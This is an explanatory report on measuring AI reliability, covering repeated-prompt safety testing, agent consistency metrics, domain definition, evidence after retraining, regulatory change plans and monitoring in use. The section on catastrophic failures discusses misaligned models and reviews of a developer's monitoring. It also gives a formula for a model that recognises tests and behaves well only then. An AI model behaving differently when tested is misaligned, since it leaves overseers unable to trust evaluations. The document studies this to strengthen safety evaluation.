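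However, agreement with the majority verdict is a poor target for a safety test. If a model refuses a request 12 times and complies 8 times, the majority verdict is "refuses", even though 40% of attempts succeed. More runs only make that verdict more stable, and an attacker can ask again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, the model complied fully at least once in 20 attempts. For half of those, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average. Testers should therefore report how often the model fails on each prompt.

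*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimated such rates for four models. Each model answered 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, first three times each and then 100 times each at temperature 0. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test, as expected, because three runs will usually miss a failure that occurs only 1% of the time.

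The comparison between models depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater predicts how many failures a deployed model will produce by multiplying its failure rate by the number of queries. At a failure rate of 5.4%, 100,000 queries would produce about 5,400 harmful answers. But this estimate applies only if the queries are like the test prompts, which came from a catalogue of risks, while most of an airline's customers ask about luggage and delays.

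Repeating prompts also cannot replace testing many different ones. Even 9,000 clean runs, 100 on each of 90 prompts, would not support a failure rate of 3 in 9,000. If the model always failed on 3% of all such prompts, a random sample of 90 would still have a 6% chance of including none of the failing prompts. To estimate an average failure rate, a tester would do much better to run 9,000 different prompts once each, if that many are available. Repeated runs are for claims about a particular task or prompt, such as pass^k or the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds.

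The claim also has to state the temperature. When Broadwater raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to about 3%. Testing at 0 gives the most repeatable answers, but it is not always the most cautious choice and may not match the setting customers use.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Few agent tests examine variation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that most such benchmarks evaluate a single action or outcome once, and that none has robustness as its main subject. To measure what these tests leave out, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

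| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each type of action are between runs |
| | Order of actions | How few edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
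| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats or tool names, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
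| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of tasks with a violation |

The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if two do. Agent B would score 1, and agent A about 0.71.

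In terms of the last two metrics in the table, the safety score described earlier is

S = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because rare but severe failures would barely lower the score. If safety made up a quarter of it, an agent that did the most severe harm in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

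The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

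Accuracy rose substantially over these two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

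Two dimensions did improve. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, although on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Reliability needs separate testing even as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but no current model is close to that accuracy on realistic tasks. At any lower accuracy, agents like A and B can have the same score but need quite different safeguards.

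Outcome consistency comes out too high when each task is run only five times. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task should score 0, but by chance some tasks will show five successes or five failures, and its expected score is 0.2. In general, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × the true score. This preserves the ranking of agents but narrows the gaps between them by a fifth.

A high score can also mean that an agent fails consistently. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found an example using a related measure in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*. They restarted agents from 12 points at which earlier attempts had failed and tried three remedies: retrying, checking the work so far, and replacing the agent. They then checked whether separate sets of runs agreed on the best remedy. For one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the sets agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen remedies succeeded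 in only 1.4% of new runs. Whenever the sets agreed, all three remedies had failed in both sets and so tied for best.

Outcome consistency has the same property, since an agent that never completes any task scores 1. The robustness metrics similarly give a perfect score to an agent whose accuracy stays at 10% when the instructions change, but 0.9 to one whose accuracy drops from 90% to 81%. Rabanser and colleagues intend the metrics to accompany accuracy, and a buyer should always consider the two together.

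The overall score may also understate progress, because most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. However, outcome consistency was well below its maximum and improved little, so the main finding still holds.

None of the scores is a reliability claim by itself. Even if an agent broke no rules on the 26 τ-bench tasks, the upper confidence bound on the share of such tasks in which it breaks a rule could be about 11%. The team also used only one set of supporting software per benchmark and relied on a language model to detect violations. They describe the metrics as a first step towards formal definitions of an agent's failures and operating conditions.

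### How to state a domain

The most direct way to state a domain for a language model is by task and deployment, as in "requests to change or refund bookings, in English, through the airline's website". The airline can then draw test cases from recorded conversations, which also supply the operational profile. This domain excludes everything else that people type into the same window, such as requests for medical advice and attempts at fraud. The airline can add a filter that passes such messages to an employee, but the filter will make mistakes too. Recorded conversations with human staff may also be unrepresentative, because customers may write differently to a machine.

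A hazard taxonomy, such as AILuminate's 12 categories, divides the domain by the harm that could result. It ensures that testers look at rare but serious requests, which a sample of ordinary conversations might not contain. But the taxonomy doesn't show how often each hazard occurs, so a failure rate averaged over its categories does not predict how often customers will receive a harmful answer. Ordinary errors, such as a refund of the wrong amount, may fit none of the categories.

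The third option is to write a program that generates the test cases. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The tester draws a graph of the things that can appear in a prompt, such as a car, a road barrier and heavy rain, and how they relate. The program picks items from the graph at random, with probabilities the tester sets, and turns them into a text prompt or passes them to a simulator that produces an image. It then gives the model the prompt and has a judge score the answer. After a fixed number of independent repetitions, it computes a confidence interval for the success rate, usually with the exact binomial method.

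Chaudhary and colleagues tried this on two models that answer questions about images. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers about simulated driving scenes.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
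| | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |

The right turn was always possible, so Qwen2-VL was wrong at least 90% of the time in rain. In one example, it advised against turning because of poor visibility. In rain, both models did better on the question about stopping than they did in clear weather, which suggests that rain made their answers more cautious overall. A tester who asked only one of the questions would have misjudged the effect of rain.

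This method makes the domain explicit, so anyone can read the program, dispute the probabilities and run it again. It also produces independent cases, which the binomial bound requires. It can generate whole conversations too, in which each question depends on whether the model refused the previous one.

But the guarantee covers only the distribution of scenes defined in the program. Qwen2-VL answered the question about turning correctly 83.2% of the time in clear weather and 6% in rain. The expected success rate would therefore be 79% if the program put rain in 5% of scenes, and 45% if it put rain in half of them. In the scenes about stopping, the road ahead either had a barrier or was empty, so the result doesn't show how the model responds to pedestrians. The judge's errors also carry over into the bound.

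The three approaches work best together. The airline could estimate its overall failure rate from recorded requests, set separate limits for the listed hazards, and use a program to generate cases that are too rare in the recordings.

### When the worst failure would be a catastrophe

An airline can refund a customer whom its agent overcharged, but developers of the most capable models also have to consider misalignment, in which a model pursues aims they did not intend and could cause irreversible harm. Testing cannot show that such failures are rare enough. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and the developer will accept a 1% chance of one catastrophe in a year. The failure rate must then be below about one in 36 billion tasks. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this would require 110 billion tests without a failure, or 300 years of use at that volume.

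Developers therefore argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the company's models, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment in all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or already known forms of misalignment. The report expresses these judgements in words and gives no sample size or confidence level for its overall conclusion.

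Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic is right that the risk is low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

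The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could judge only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion before publication.

Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm, but it supports a narrower claim than good behaviour would. It means that a misaligned model would probably fail to cause a catastrophe, and it stops applying once models become capable enough, which may be soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a November assessment with much more access to internal data, again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July to be low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed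 the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Tests of a model's behaviour have a further weakness if the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose that it misbehaves in a share p of real cases, recognises a share r of the tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Then

measured failure rate = p × (1 − r)

If a model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean results count as only about 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests provides any evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, so r, the fraction of tests recognised, is uncertain.

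Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

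## How long a reliability claim stays valid

A locked neural network does not wear out, so a claim about its reliability would hold indefinitely if neither the network nor its surroundings changed. The claim's period of validity is therefore a guess at how soon something will change. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. Changes in users and surroundings undermine a different premise of the claim.

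### What can void a claim

| Change | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | A developer retrains the forklift's network | The system in use is the one that passed |
| New prompt or tool | An airline renames a field in its booking database | The same, although the model is untouched |
| Supplier's unannounced update | The company that hosts the airline's model replaces it overnight | The same, but the airline does not know |
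| Shift in users or surroundings | Warehouse staff start wearing dark winter coats | The tests resemble real use |
| Use outside the stated domain | Someone drives the forklift into the yard | None, because the claim never covered the yard |

A change in the rules can also void a claim. If the airline shortens its refund period, some answers that the test oracle marked correct become wrong.

An operator who runs a model on its own computers can check whether the model has changed since testing by comparing the stored weights with the tested ones. If the operator rents the model over the internet and sees only its answers, it can ask the supplier for a version that won't change, or send the same 200 prompts every day and compare the replies. If an update changes the answers to 2% of such prompts, the set has a 98% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Answers also vary without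 any update, so the operator first has to measure the normal variation.

For systems that update themselves, Pan and colleagues would treat every retained update as a new version that must qualify again. This is demanding because frequent updates leave little time to test each version. If a fleet meets 1,000 people a day and updates every night, live tests of any one version could support a claimed miss rate no lower than about 1 in 330.

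### How much evidence survives an update

Suppose the forklift's network detected everyone in 300,000 live encounters, which supports a claim that its miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The developer then retrains it to reduce unnecessary stops, and the new version has detected everyone in 3,000 encounters since. The miss rate the developer can claim for the new version depends on how the developer uses the old record.

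| Treatment of the old tests | Assumption | Supported miss rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | None about the old version | 1 in 1,000 |
| Keep them all | The new version is certainly no worse | 1 in 101,000 |
| Count each as a tenth of a test | A tenth is the right discount | 1 in 11,000 |
| Keep them, with some doubt | The new version is no worse, with 90% confidence | 1 in 3,300 |
| Keep them, with less doubt | The same, with 97% confidence | 1 in 65,000 |

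Discounting old tests by a fixed fraction is simple but hard to defend, because the fraction isn't based on any measurement of the network. Even if each old test counts as only a tenth of a new one, the old tests together count as 30,000, ten times the 3,000 new ones. If retraining had raised the miss rate to 1 in 2,000, the new version would still have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 new tests.

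The last two rows use conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose the old record makes an assessor 99% sure that the old version missed at most 1 person in 65,000. If the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, the 1% and 10% doubts add up to at most 11%, which leaves 89% confidence that the new version meets the same rate. The method then assumes the worst about the remaining 11%. If the assessor is instead 97% confident that the new version is no worse, the total doubt is 4%, which is within the 5% allowed, so the assessor can keep the old figure without any new tests.

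The reliability claim therefore depends almost entirely on how sure the assessor is that retraining did no harm. Regulators already rely on judgements of this kind. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites the American regulatory route for devices "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and a French rule that changes to a railway must keep it at least as safe. But a developer could hardly justify being 97% sure from experience. The zero-failure rule would require about 100 comparable retrainings, none of which made the network worse, and checking each one at a miss rate near 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of tests.

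Doubt also limits what new tests can achieve. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%, because the assessor has not ruled out that it always fails. Ten tests without a failure reduce this rate to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%, but no number of such tests brings it below 0.1%.

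Certainty that the new version is no worse does not remove every difficulty. An assessor might take the probabilities believed for the old version's failure rate, apply them to the new version and update them with the new tests. This sounds cautious, but Littlewood and colleagues prove that it can be optimistic. Suppose that the old version has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing once in 100 demands. If the same holds for the new version, 1,000 clean tests practically rule out the bad case, and the expected failure rate drops to about 1 in 21 million. Now suppose that retraining improved the bad case to one failure in 1,000. The new version is certainly no worse, yet 1,000 clean tests no longer rule out the bad case, and the expected rate is about 1 in 25,000. (The pooled bound of 1 in 101,000 avoids this problem because it does not start from beliefs about the old version.)

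If the developer stored labelled images from the old encounters, the best course is to run the new version on them. At 1,000 images a second, 300,000 images take five minutes. The result counts as fresh evidence as long as the developer did not retrain on those images or use them to choose among candidate versions. It covers only detection, because the developer cannot tell from a recording how people would have reacted if the forklift had braked at a different moment.

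The developer can also run the new version in what Herd and colleagues call shadow mode, in which it processes live images while the old version keeps control. Anyone whom the new version misses is either someone whom the old version also missed or someone on whom the two disagree, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of people whom only the new version misses

People then only have to check the disagreements. After 30,000 encounters without a harmful disagreement, the combined bound is about 1 in 7,400. Labelling all 30,000 would take more work but give a tighter bound of 1 in 10,000.

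### Lost abilities and regression suites

In ordinary software, an update to one component may affect only some of the paths through a program. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* uses this to avoid measuring the unaffected paths again. This approach does not carry over to a neural network, because one weight can contribute to the answers for very different images. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training data, so it can weaken an ability that those data do not exercise.

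A detector with two weights is enough to show this. It computes a score from how upright a shape is and how much yellow it contains, and reports a person if the score exceeds 0.5:

| | Upright | Yellow | Old score (weights 0.8 and 0) | New score (weights 0.4 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a yellow vest | 1 | 1 | 0.8, detected | 0.8, detected |
| Stack of pallets | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56, false alarm | 0.28, ignored |
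| Person in grey | 1 | 0 | 0.8, detected | 0.4, missed |

The developer retrained the detector on images of pallets and of people in vests to stop the false alarms. The retrained detector gets all of those images right but no longer detects the person in grey. Weights of 0.6 and 0 would have handled all three cases, but nothing in the new data favoured them. Including old images in the retraining reduces the problem, as long as the developer knows which abilities need examples.

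A regression suite is a set of tests that developers repeat on every new version to find abilities that the new version has lost, which an average may hide. For example, if the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 images and the new one fails on 15, the new version may have corrected 15 failures and introduced 10. The new failures matter if all 10 are images of people in grey, because the system may have become worse at handling such images.

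Passing the suite does not show that the new version is as reliable as the old. Developers often add cases after incidents, so the suite reflects past incidents instead of real use, and they may tune later versions until its cases pass. Failures can also mislead. If the suite contains only images that the old version got right, the old version necessarily scores 100%. A new version with the same true failure rate of 1%, but with errors on different images, would fail about 1% of the suite and look worse. A fair comparison must also include the images the old version got wrong.

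### Approving changes in advance

A certificate under Common Criteria, a security framework, covers one version of a product in one configuration. Patel points out that when a vendor releases a security patch, the customer must either install it and leave the certified version behind or keep the certified version with a known weakness. Procedures exist for extending a certificate to minor updates, but they take longer than attackers need to exploit the weakness. Keeping a certificate current is even harder when an AI system is retrained, because a small change to the training data can alter every weight.

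Patel considers two alternatives. One is to certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them. The other is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Neither is yet in a form that certification bodies can use. In the forklift, the laser scanner could be the stable core, but its certificate would not bound the collision rate if the network began to miss more people.

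Medical regulators have gone further with the first idea. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer obtain approval for future changes when it applies to sell a device, or when it submits a later change. The current American guidance for AI-enabled devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency made final in August 2025. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, describes the same three parts:

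- a description of the specific changes and the reasons for them
- a change plan, with the test data, methods and acceptance criteria for each change, and the steps for releasing it and telling users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together

All changes must stay within the device's original intended use. The maker of an eye test could plan to retrain it on newer photographs from the same kind of patients, but could not turn it into a test for another disease. According to IMDRF, the criteria a new version must meet should be quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. The manufacturer needs a mechanism that stops the release of any version that fails them. Changing the plan itself will probably require a new authorisation.

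Under the plan, the pass mark and test method carry over to each new version, but the old test result does not, so each version must be tested again. If the plan allows each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower the eye test's sensitivity from 87% to 82%. Comparing every version with the authorised performance prevents this, and IMDRF also expects manufacturers to monitor cumulative changes. The plan should also limit the number of attempts at the test, as a secret test suite should, because an inadequate version can pass by chance.

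A plan of this kind cannot describe an update that an outside supplier has not announced. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy, asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to suppliers' updates, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Covington reports that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. The FDA also asked whether closer monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. That would make sense only if monitoring would find a problem before it harmed many patients.

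Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027 include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices and drafting guidance on generative AI.

### Monitoring in use

Testers don't need labels to check whether inputs still belong to the domain. A detector can compare each camera image with the training data and flag unfamiliar ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images and the camera takes ten images a second, it will raise 360 false flags an hour, too many to stop the forklift each time. The forklift could instead stop only when most images in a minute are unfamiliar. This rule would detect that the forklift had driven into the yard, but it would miss a strange object that appears for two seconds.

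Such a detector also cannot recognise a change in the mix of familiar conditions. If people in dark coats rise from 5% to 10% of encounters, each image may still look ordinary to the detector. Counting how often each condition occurs works better. At the old rate, the operator would expect about 50 dark coats in 1,000 independent encounters, so 100 would be a clear sign of change. The operator can then recalculate the miss rate with the new proportions.

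Neither check shows that the network has started to miss more people in familiar conditions. For that, the operator needs to count misses and test the count as it grows. A sequential test compares how well two rates explain the record so far, here the claimed 1 in 100,000 and a tenfold higher 1 in 10,000. After k misses in n encounters, the ratio is approximately

10ᵏ × e^(−0.00009 × n)

Each miss multiplies the ratio by ten, and each clean encounter lowers it slightly. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches 20. If the claim is true, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Two misses within about 17,900 encounters are enough to set it off, as are three within about 43,500.

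Suppose that ten forklifts together meet 1,000 people a day. The second row uses a test designed to detect a doubling.

| True miss rate | Average encounters before the alarm | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, ten times the claim | 27,500 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 50,000, twice the claim | 839,000 | 2.3 years |

These times assume that the network is already worse when monitoring starts. If it deteriorates after 100,000 clean encounters, the ratio will have fallen to about 1 in 8,100 by then, and the first alarm takes about nine more weeks on average. Operators can avoid this delay by never letting the ratio fall below 1, but then even a sound system will eventually set off a false alarm.

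Which event the operator counts matters even more. The scanner catches 99% of the network's misses, so an operator who counted only collisions would wait about 100 times as long for the first alarm in the table, or seven and a half years. An operator who logged every time the scanner stopped the forklift for a person the network missed would get the same warning in four weeks.

### Failures nobody notices

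The alarm can count only registered misses. When the true miss rate is ten times the claimed rate, the alarm takes an average of 27,500 encounters to sound if every miss is registered, and about 151,000 if the operator registers half of them. If the operator registers only a tenth, the apparent miss rate equals the claimed one, and the alarm will probably never sound.

Failures that go unnoticed are often missed cases. Specialists examine everyone the eye test refers, so they discover its false alarms within weeks. But in the example of 1,000 people with diabetes, no specialist examines the roughly 757 people the test does not refer. These include the 15 it wrongly clears, whose disease may not be found for years. Field data from the referrals would therefore quickly reveal a rise in false alarms but would hardly reveal a fall in sensitivity.

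The clinic can send a random sample of cleared patients to specialists. A sample of 100 would contain two of the missed cases on average, so the clinic would need a much larger sample to measure the miss rate well. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists a similar check among the FDA's options for monitoring after sale, with independent clinicians reviewing a sample of real inputs and outputs.

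Two independent ways of finding failures also help estimate how many remain hidden. Suppose customer complaints reveal 15 of an airline agent's errors in a month, staff reviews across all conversations reveal 20, and five errors appear on both lists. The reviewers found a third of the errors customers reported. If they also found a third of all errors, there were about 60, and the airline knows of only 30. The true total is probably higher, because obvious errors are more likely to appear on both lists, and customers who receive too large a refund rarely complain.
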